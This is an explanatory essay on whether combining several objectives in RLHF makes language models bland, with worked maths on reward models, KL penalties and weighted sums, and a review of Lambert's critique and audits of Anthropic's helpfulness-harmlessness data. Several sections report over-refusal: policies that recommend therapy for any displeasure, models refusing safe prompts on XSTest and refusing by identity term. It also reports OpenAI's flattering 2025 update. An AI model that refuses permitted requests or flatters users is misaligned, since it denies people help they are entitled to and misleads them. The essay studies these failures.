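# Whether combining several objectives in RLHF makes language models bland

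## How several goals become one reward, and what "bland" means

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model that has only learned to continue web text may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, the best-known part of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second network scores highly.

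Developers want an assistant to be useful, decline to help with crimes, get its facts right, be pleasant and not go on too long. The training procedure takes one number per answer, so developers have to combine these goals into a single score. Many readers find the resulting prose bland. One explanation is that combining the goals causes the blandness, because an answer that has to satisfy all of them tends to contain nothing that any of them penalises. Others are that the cause is the particular data and weights developers chose, or that optimising preference scores might narrow a model's output even with a single goal. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the procedure changes the probability of an answer and which fault readers mean by "bland".

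### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes the recipe that OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, the model learns to imitate about ten thousand example answers until it responds to questions dependably. The result is called the starting model. People then compare answers to tens of thousands of prompts, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, the model answers some thirty thousand prompts and the reward model scores each attempt. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

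Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, puts it, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. But a pile of choices is not yet a number. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form, where r is the reward and A and B are two answers to the same prompt:

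P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B in 73 cases out of 100, A's reward ends up about 1 higher than B's.

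A reward of 3 means nothing by itself, because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The usual way of fitting a reward model also ignores how strongly a rater preferred one answer to another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark the strength of each preference, but used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

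### The price of leaving the starting model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what would happen if the policy had nothing to do but collect reward. Its best course would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so better reward models are no cure. Developers instead charge the policy for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

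KL(policy ‖ start) = sum over all answers of: policy's probability × ln(policy's probability ÷ starting probability)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. Training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if the policy had not moved, and ln 2, or 0.69, if the policy always answered A. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that people in the field call it one. Nobody can sum over every possible answer of several hundred words, so in practice trainers sample answers from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log probabilities.

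KL in this direction heavily penalizes a policy for adopting answers the starting model hardly ever gave, but only lightly for dropping answers. A policy that dropped 99% of the starting model's output, measured by probability, and kept the remaining 1% in its old proportions would be only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the starting model. The training runs of Bai and colleagues typically stayed under 100 nats, which still allows a policy to drop a great deal of the starting model's output.

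With the charge included, the policy's task is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ start)

where β is a number that the developer sets. In the two-answer case, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Four possible policies then come out as follows.

| Share of answer A | Average reward | KL (nats) | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
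| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1 the best of the four is the policy that gives A 73% of the time, and going further costs more than it earns. At β = 0.1 it pays to go nearly all the way. There is an exact formula for the best policy:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives the result by dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of ln(policy ÷ start) − reward/β. Since reward/β is the logarithm of exp(reward/β), the two terms combine into a single log ratio between the policy and the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Dividing the reweighted model by Z makes its probabilities add up to one, and the quantity can then be written as a KL divergence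 minus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the reweighted starting model, divided by Z.

β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat the policy moves from the starting model. A high β keeps the policy close to that model, and a low β lets it move further to increase reward. β also determines how strongly a mild preference affects the policy. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, raters prefer A 73% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that started at 50–50 also gives A 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, and B almost disappears. The starting model also affects the result. If it gave B only 10% of the time and B's reward were 1 higher than A's, B's share at β = 1 would rise to only 23%.

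The formula describes the end point of training, but real runs can stop well before it. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that they could have left it out. With β that small, a fully trained model would give practically only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, but their models did not get that far. The length of training can therefore matter as much as β.

The same formula covers much more than the 2022 recipe. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The formula also holds when a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this case as different from RLHF only in the source of the reward. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some developers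 train several specialist models and distil them into one, but according to Lambert most RLHF implementations in 2026 still have the KL penalty.

### Turning several goals into one number

The formula accepts a reward from any source. Problems arise when the goals behind the reward conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) still treats them as competing, because a refusal may make a model safer but less helpful. Developers can turn several goals into one training signal in four broad ways.

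- Pooling: collect comparisons for each goal separately and fit one reward model to all of them, as Anthropic did for its 2022 assistant.
- Weighted sum: fit a reward model for each goal, multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add.
- Switching: let a rule choose which reward applies, for instance harmlessness when an answer looks dangerous and helpfulness otherwise.
- Constraint: maximise one goal while keeping the others above a floor, as Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, do.

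The weights can determine whether a model answers or refuses. In an invented example, someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. A full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0 and 1. With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, the full answer totals −0.1 and the refusal 0.7. If the weights are swapped, the full answer totals 1.1 and the refusal 0.3. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, so at β = 0.2 a policy that began at 50–50 ends up refusing 98% of the time under the first weights and answering 98% of the time under the second, with the same reward models. With equal weights, both responses total 0.5 and the policy stays where it was. Conflict between goals can therefore leave a model closer to its starting point than either goal alone would. Pooling also weights the goals, but implicitly, through the amount of data for each.

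No choice of weights removes the conflict between goals. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and choosing among such policies means deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that using a weighted sum of training losses (the error measures that training reduces) can miss adjustments that would have improved both goals. Where the goals pull in opposite directions, there may be no such adjustment.

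Commercial developers also combine several objectives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's considerations when choosing reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the finished model. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. That model was excessively agreeable rather than bland, so a badly balanced mixture can evidently cause problems other than blandness.

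### Several goals, several raters

Fitting one reward to people who disagree differs from combining goals, although both produce a single number. An editor who scores essays for accuracy and for wit, then adds the scores, is combining two goals using only one person's judgment. If a thousand readers vote on which of two limericks is funnier, they are all judging the same goal, and a reward fitted to their votes averages their different senses of humour.

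The Bradley-Terry formula turns the second sort of disagreement into a small gap in reward. If 60% of readers prefer limerick A, the fitted gap is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether 40% of readers detested A or every reader wavered and leaned slightly towards it. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either limerick would then write A 98% of the time. Splits of this size are common, and Korbak and colleagues cite rater agreement of 68% in one well-known RLHF project and 72% in another.

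In real data the two operations are hard to separate. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things a single reward has to account for, along with the rater's psychology and culture. A rater asked only "which is better?" silently weighs several of these. So a reward that comes from one question may still combine many goals, and anyone who claims to train on a single goal has to show that the raters judged only that goal.

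### Four meanings of "bland"

Complaints about RLHF models are often grouped together. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) treats refusals, evasiveness, self-doubt, hedging, repeated phrases and reduced diversity as symptoms of one mismatch between what developers train for and what they want. Whether these problems share a cause is part of the dispute. It helps to sort them into four faults, which can all be illustrated with the question "Was Napoleon a great man?"

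An *evasive* model refuses, deflects or gives stock cautions instead of answering. For example, it might say, "I can't make judgments about historical figures. You may wish to consult a historian." Training on a single goal can produce this fault. In the experiments of *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained on a harmlessness reward alone refused most prompts, and it got the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score of the models compared.

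A *hedged* answer addresses the question but doesn't take a position. An example is "Napoleon was a complex figure. Many admire his legal reforms, while others stress the human cost of his wars. It depends on what you value." This answer may be true, and it might satisfy a reader who wanted a survey of opinion, so whether hedging is a fault depends on what the person asked for.

*Generic style* is competent prose whose voice doesn't seem to belong to anyone in particular. For example, a model asked about Napoleon might answer, "Yes. Napoleon was a visionary leader whose remarkable achievements left a lasting mark on the world." The answer takes a clear position, but the same description would fit Alexander or Bismarck just as well.

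*Low variety*, which researchers often call mode collapse, only shows when several answers are compared. If a model is asked the same question about Napoleon fifty times, forty-six of the replies might open at Austerlitz and close on Saint Helena, even if each is excellent on its own. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that research on this kind of variation lacks a shared vocabulary, and separates variety of ideas from variety of expression and of plot, since stories can differ in wording and still share most of their events. Sameness is sometimes desirable, as when a model is asked repeatedly for the capital of France.

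These faults can occur separately. A model's answers may be varied but hedged. Its fifty replies about Napoleon might bring up the Civil Code, the failed expedition to Haiti, the looted paintings and the reform of the schools, yet all end with "it depends". Another model may be vivid but repetitive, opening all fifty replies with the same image of a wet grey horse outside Moscow. A model can also make a good joke while refusing to answer. Dhingra similarly distinguishes variety across answers from many viewpoints within one answer, and reports that current models favour including many viewpoints in each answer at the expense of variety across answers. Such a model looks diverse on a test that counts the viewpoints in each reply, but uniform on one that compares replies with one another.

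The question about combining goals may have a different answer for each meaning of "bland". A standard reward model scores one answer at a time. It can learn to penalize a refusal, a noncommittal answer or a cliché, and the weights a developer gives to different goals can reduce or worsen those faults. It cannot detect that the same good answer has come up forty-six times, and adding more rewards of the same kind does not change this. In the standard objective, only the KL penalty protects variety, and only weakly. Combining goals could therefore explain why a model refuses without explaining why it repeats itself, and a count of refusals is poor evidence about repetition.

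## The view that balancing many rewards makes answers bland

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, has spent years training language models and blames that training for their mediocre prose. The fullest case for this is *Why AI writing is mid* ("mid" is slang for mediocre), an essay he published in his newsletter, Interconnects, in late 2025. In Lambert's experience, models occasionally produce a great sentence but seldom several in a row, and good AI writing "feels like a lucky find". The essay gives five reasons, only one of which is strictly about combining objectives.

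Lambert argues that style is never the main goal of preference training. Developers balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and among so many rewards a single one, such as style, will "have a harder time standing out". Lambert adds that style is hard to measure, so developers are less likely to optimise it. This is a separate problem, because a quality that nobody measures earns no reward however many other objectives there are.

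Another reason is that companies tune their models for "the average user" and give them a few intended personalities, largely because predictable models are useful to the companies. Users probably disagree about what good writing is, so pleasing the average one suppresses quirks. A further reason is that good writing takes longer to read. Most people who open ChatGPT want to extract some information quickly. Companies also often pay the people who create training data by the item, which gives those people a small financial reason to pass over a rich or complicated answer.

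The last two depend neither on the number of goals nor on disagreement among raters. One is that training exploits easy signals that have little to do with good writing, such as raters' liking for flattery and length. Lambert thinks this is closely related to style's difficulty in standing out, but a reward based only on the question "which answer is better?" would also favor flattery and length. The other is neutrality. Developers train models not to express strong opinions, whereas the best writing "unabashedly shares a clear opinion". Neutrality may well be one of the goals being combined, but a model trained for neutrality alone would presumably hedge at least as much. The problem is therefore the goal itself, and balancing it against others might even help.

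Lambert also sees a commercial conflict between goals. He believes that no company will give up any ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose after what was reportedly only light fine-tuning, but the company withdrew it almost at once because it was slow and expensive to run. Lambert proposes giving a model a strong personality from the start of its later training. The closest example so far was Sydney, the early Bing chatbot that alarmed its users and that Microsoft quickly shut down.

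The essay's main evidence is that base models, which have only learned to continue text, can write well, though unreliably, and that the accepted chatbot style comes almost entirely from later training. If so, something in that later training makes answers bland, but combining rewards is only one of several parts of it.

### Allies and replies

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data labellers for an essay in *The Atlantic*. In a summary of the essay, *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) argues that good writing is not a business priority, so other training goals get in the way. Sun also blames the difficulty of measuring writing quality and the models' lack of real-life experience. One of the labellers, hired by Scale AI to evaluate writing, had to judge tone by counting exclamation marks and grade fan fiction on its "factuality".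 Scoring stories this way would probably make them blander.

Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports a similar concession from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told developers in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 after deciding to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. But a company can neglect writing without combining rewards. The flattery episode at OpenAI is closer to Lambert's mechanism, because each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal. So adding new rewards can apparently weaken the influence of an existing one in a commercial model.

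Some of the replies accept Lambert's diagnosis but blame a different cause. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* (Read Max), the journalist Max Read argues that too few people want ambitious prose to make training for it worthwhile. He compares chatbot prose to the short items at the front of a magazine, which overworked staff wrote in a smooth, knowing, faintly humorous voice that readers found easy to read. If the comparison is fair, deadlines and undemanding readers are enough to produce a generic style, even without training on a weighted sum of rewards.

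Lambert's writing from other years also offers different explanations. In 2024, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* credited the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 models on a public leaderboard to their "more fun personality", and treated preference training as a way to make models more enjoyable. The damage came when developers pushed the same methods too far to raise their scores from automated judges. In 2026, in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert found that models had barely improved at long non-fiction while going from okay to superhuman at coding and mathematics. Lambert wrote, "I do not think writing is just ignored", and attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of writing and the lack of good training data.

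If competition from other goals were the main obstacle to good prose, a model trained primarily to write should write well. The few cases on record are discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses a critic's study of fiction by the Chinese model R1, with further examples from an experimental OpenAI model trained specifically for fiction. The critic objects to the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase meant to wow the reader at once, such as emotions "dyed and draped over sentences". In August 2026 a reviewer tried a model from a new lab that regards the sameness of AI prose as a training problem. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found the prose less predictable but not necessarily better. These cases suggest that putting writing first changes the prose, as Lambert would expect, and that the result depends on which qualities the developer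 rewards.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* holds that living prose has a quality that nobody can quantify or put on a checklist. If so, no reward can capture it, and the number of competing rewards hardly matters. Sun describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. In 2023 the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty asked literary agents, professors and students taking master's degrees in writing for a set of criteria for *New Yorker*-style stories. They produced fourteen, including whether a story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. In blind grading, expert readers and language models both reached high levels of agreement, even on originality. A dull story would score badly on these criteria despite their number, so the choice of objectives seems to matter more than how many are combined.

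Some researchers expect extra objectives to make text less formulaic. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a policy can exploit a single learned reward by producing repetitive or formulaic text. Scoring attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately makes this harder, because poor text must score well on all of them.

A reader who replied to Lambert at Interconnects doubted that any reward would help. If someone cloned the best human writer a billion times, the reader wrote, everyone would soon tire of that writer's habits. The same reader had loved the explanations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a week, until "imagine a football field" became tiresome. This complaint is about low variety, a problem that a distinctive voice makes worse.

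### How one goal loses out in a sum

Lambert's phrase about standing out can be made exact. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) prove that a small training step on a combined score changes each reward's average in proportion to that reward's covariance with the combined score. Training therefore raises a reward if answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on it, and lowers it if they tend to do badly.

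Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, write out this covariance for rewards that the developer has first put on a common scale:

covariance of goal k with the total = weight of k + sum over the other goals of: weight × correlation with k

Suppose a developer gives helpfulness, clarity, correctness and style a weight of 1 each. Each pair of the first three has a correlation of 0.5, and style is uncorrelated with all of them. Helpfulness, clarity and correctness then each have a covariance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 with the total, while style has a covariance of 1, so style improves half as fast as the others despite having the same weight. If striking prose tends to be a little less clear and correct, so that style has a correlation of −0.4 with each of the others, its covariance with the total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Training on the total then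 makes the style worse, even though the developer has rewarded it.

These numbers are invented, but goals do lose out in this way in real training. Lu and Jiang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, on mathematics problems. It ended at 53.5% correct when accuracy was the only reward, but at 35.9% when they added rewards for brevity and clarity in an ordinary weighted sum. Accuracy fell much less from its peak when it was the only goal, so most of the decline in the combined run came from training on the goals together.

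The result varied a great deal by model. Across ten methods of combining the rewards and three small models, accuracy suffered in 19 of 30 runs, and 18 of those were on two closely related models. On the third, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three goals at once. Summing rewards can therefore worsen performance on one goal, but it doesn't always do so.

The goals that suffer tend to be the harder ones. In *GDPO*, which presents a method developed at NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that if one goal is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They also found that a common training procedure loses information when it combines rewards. The procedure samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and rescales each total against the rest of the group. For example, if two answers are graded pass or fail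 on correctness and style, and one fails both, the other gets the same reinforcement whether it passes one or both.

These results support Lambert's point about style, though only by analogy, because none of the experiments included a reward for literary style. They give less support to the popular idea that combined goals produce a compromise. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news articles, the summed reward pushed it to an extreme. Its summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about four, becoming more faithful to the articles but covering almost nothing in them.

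### Does a weighted sum favour the middle answer?

There is a good mathematical reason to expect compromise. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, show how the best policy for a weighted sum relates to the policies a developer would get by training on each goal separately. For two goals, with weights w and 1 − w and the usual KL penalty, the relation is

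combined policy ∝ (policy for goal 1)^w × (policy for goal 2)^(1 − w)

It follows from the exponential formula for the best policy, which *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) also gives for several rewards. The logarithm of each single-goal policy is the logarithm of the starting model plus reward ÷ β, minus a constant. A weighted average of two such logarithms averages the rewards and leaves the starting model's term unchanged.

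Multiplying probabilities penalizes any answer that one of the goals makes rare. Suppose one single-goal policy would give an answer 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. With equal weights, the product is √(0.9 × 0.001), or 0.03. An answer that each policy gives 10% of the time scores 0.1, more than three times as high. So the combined policy's most likely answer may not be the most likely under either single-goal policy, which is what people mean when they say that balancing makes a model bland.

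Whether the middle answer wins depends on the scores. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a model is equally likely to give a bold, a cautious or a middle answer to a prompt. The example has two cases, and the middle answer is weak in one and strong in the other.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Cautious | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
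| Middle (weak) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle (strong) | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

In the weak version, a model trained on the unweighted total at β = 1 gives the middle answer about 6% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the bold and cautious answers. Changing the weights never makes the middle answer score highest. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, the bold answer scores 3 + 6w, the cautious answer 9 − 6w and the middle answer always 5. At w = 0.5 the bold and cautious answers both score 6, and moving w either way raises one of them.

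The weak middle answer might still be common after training if the starting model often gave it. If it started with a share of 80%, and the other two answers with 10% each, it would still have 35% after training. But the blandness would then have come from the starting model, and training on the total reward would have reduced it.

The strong version, by contrast, gets about 79% of the probability on the unweighted total and ranks first for any w between one third and two thirds. A model trained on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone would give it only 12% of the time. Here, combining the goals does create a habit that neither would have produced by itself.

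On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, a straight line from the bold answer to the cautious one passes through (6, 6). Some choice of weights will rank a middle answer first if it lies above that line, but none will if it lies below. The weak answer, at (5, 5), lies below the line, even though neither of the other two beats it on both goals. Because the training objective uses average reward, a policy that gives the bold answer half the time and the cautious answer half the time, averaging 6 on each goal, scores higher than one that always gives the weak answer.

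The same rule holds for any number of answers. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) proves that if the set of best available trade-offs bulges outwards, suitable weights can reach essentially every point on it. If the set sags inwards, a weighted sum finds only the ends. The book's example is a farmer who wants a large field and a short fence. Every square field is a defensible compromise, but area grows with the square of the side, while the length of fencing grows only in proportion to the side. With equal weights, a small field therefore scores worse than no field at all, and an endless field scores best.

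The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In this version, the trade-off curve bends inwards. Learning with a weighted sum found only the extreme solutions, while an algorithm that tracked the whole set of trade-offs missed only one.

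A weighted sum lets a high mark on one goal make up for a low mark on another. The idea that a balanced answer contains nothing any goal penalises better fits a rule that scores each answer by the worse of its two marks. Under that rule the bold and cautious answers score 3, while the middle answer scores 5 in the weak version and 7 in the strong one, so it comes first in both. At β = 1 its share is 79% in the weak version and 96% in the strong one. A similar rule, Chebyshev scoring, ranks options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that it can find compromises in regions that a weighted sum misses. A developer who switched from a weighted sum to a worst-goal rule could therefore, in principle, get more middling answers.

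### What the view has to show

A weighted sum can make answers bland only if good compromises exist on ordinary prompts. If someone asks how to boil an egg, nearly every answer is harmless, so the harmlessness reward adds about the same amount to all of them and leaves the best policy unchanged. Any pull towards the middle has to come from goals that do conflict on this question, such as thoroughness and brevity. For some other requests, the only good answers lie far apart, and the textbook on multicriteria optimisation describes such cases as either-or decisions. A request for a poison recipe may be one of them, in which case combining helpfulness and harmlessness produces either an answer or a refusal, depending on the weights, rather than a compromise.

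For the view to hold, good compromises must also read as bland, but an answer can score (7, 7) without being bland because neither score measures voice. Asked how much of a painkiller is dangerous, a model could give the figure, describe the first symptoms and say when to call an ambulance, all in plain and vivid sentences, and that answer might earn 7 on both goals. If the developer added a reward for voice with the same weight, the strong middle answer would lead the bold one by only 2 points on the original two goals. A bold answer that scored more than 2 points higher on voice would overtake it, and the extra objective would then make the model less bland.

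The view makes a different prediction for each kind of blandness:

- Evasive answers: adding a harmlessness reward to a helpfulness reward should increase refusals, mainly on prompts where no answer does well on both. On plainly harmless prompts the refusal rate should hardly move.
- Hedged answers: a model trained on the combined reward should hedge more than a model trained on either goal alone. This is the view's most distinctive prediction, because the strong middle answer becomes common only when the goals are combined.
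- Generic style: each added reward that conflicts with style, or ignores it, should make the prose flatter. A larger weight on a good measure of style should restore some of the voice.
- Low variety: the view gives little reason to expect any effect. In the three-answer example, training on helpfulness alone gives the bold answer 98% of the time when the middle is weak and 88% when it is strong. Training on the total leaves no answer above 47% in the first case and 79% in the second, so the combined goals preserve more variety than the single one.

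## The view that bad data and weights made models evasive

Anthropic's early chat models deflected many questions that they could have answered both usefully and safely. If combining helpfulness with harmlessness makes a model evasive, the extra refusals should fall mainly on requests that can't be answered that way. The company's researchers decided that they had collected the wrong comparisons and balanced the two goals badly. By the end of 2022 they had an assistant that still pursued both goals and, by their account, hardly ever evaded a question.

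### The same advice for every sensitive question

Bai and colleagues believed their April 2022 paper was the first to study the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness explicitly. Early in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

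Their evidence came from their largest reward model, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To find the typical range of scores for each kind of request, they first scored the replies in their comparison data. These replies came from ordinary requests for help and from "red-teaming" conversations, in which paid workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful. The researchers then scored the policy's replies to new prompts as its training went on. On red-team prompts, its average score rose into the upper tail of the range, where the data contained few replies, but on ordinary requests it stayed well inside the range. The policy had therefore earned most of the available reward for harmlessness but could still gain much more for helpfulness.

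A high harmlessness score can reflect superb handling of dangerous requests, but the policy could also earn one easily. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. To use it, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Liu and colleagues later found the same tendency towards the easier goal in other tasks.

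### Why a refusal got the best score

The workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in the helpfulness conversations and the more harmful one in the red-team conversations, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

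Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery, and the model offers a plan in one reply and writes "I can't answer that" in the other. The worker picks the plan, so the conversation continues with the model already helping. The refusal goes into the training data as the better reply, although nobody judged it to be good. It would be better still to explain the likely consequences and ask why the person needs the money, but the reward model learns this only if such a reply appears in a pair.

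Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiator" for a model that could talk people out of harmful plans. They wrote that their models never learned, beyond the first turn of a conversation, what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because if a refusal is the least harmful reply available, a model learns to refuse quickly and has no better reply to learn from.

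The researchers collected the data this way partly because other work at Anthropic needed conversations in which users fully succeeded in tricking a model. Workers in early versions of the experiment had also found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and often made mistakes. The researchers advised other developers to have workers choose the best reply instead.

An outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), found the data even poorer than this account suggests. The auditors read a random tenth of the 42,000 red-team conversations that the dataset marks as preferred. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% it failed by writing nonsense, misunderstanding the question or repeating it. The other 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because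 the alternative was worse. The auditors read each conversation once and did all the labelling themselves, so another team might get somewhat different percentages. They also found innocent red-team prompts, such as one asking the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

The auditors then tested how the data affected three older models, which they chose because none had undergone extensive safety training. They trained each model with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without conversations whose prompts contained any of fifty identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows the share of safe prompts that each model refused on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look alarming.

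| Model | Helpfulness data only | Both goals | Both goals, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Adding the harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more. In a further test, the auditors named different groups in otherwise identical safe questions. The GPT-2 model trained on both goals refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about the young and 20% of those about older people. A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness cannot explain that difference, because the questions are equally safe. The auditors' explanation is that some identity terms appear mostly in the red-team conversations and others mostly in the helpful ones, so a model learns to treat certain words as signs of danger.

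Removing the identity terms reduced refusals in two of the three models, but they remained far above zero, so these associations explain only some of the refusals. Some of the others may have been apologies for not understanding, because the auditors detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's answers after training on both goals, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

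*SEAL* (2024), another audit of the same data, found that refusals make up 4.8% of the preferred replies and 4.8% of the rejected ones, so an overall preference for refusals doesn't explain the evasiveness either. Refusals are probably rejected more often on ordinary requests and preferred more often on red-team prompts. If so, a model trained on this data has to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart, and it becomes evasive when it mistakes an ordinary request for a red-team prompt.

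### Mixing and weighting the goals

Bai and colleagues' reward model experiments fit this account. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two kinds of comparison. They varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons so that the amount of data would not affect the result.

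A reward model trained entirely on one goal did significantly worse on the other than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests it had learned something close to the opposite of that goal. For example, given two replies to someone planning a bank robbery, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will tend to give the useful plan the higher score, which is the wrong choice on harmlessness. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could do well on both goals, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

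The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed the weights. They multiplied the training loss on harmlessness comparisons by a factor λ:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

When λ rose from 1 to 10, the smallest model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, but the largest lost only 1.5%. Average accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a λ a little above 2 gives the two goals about equal weight overall.

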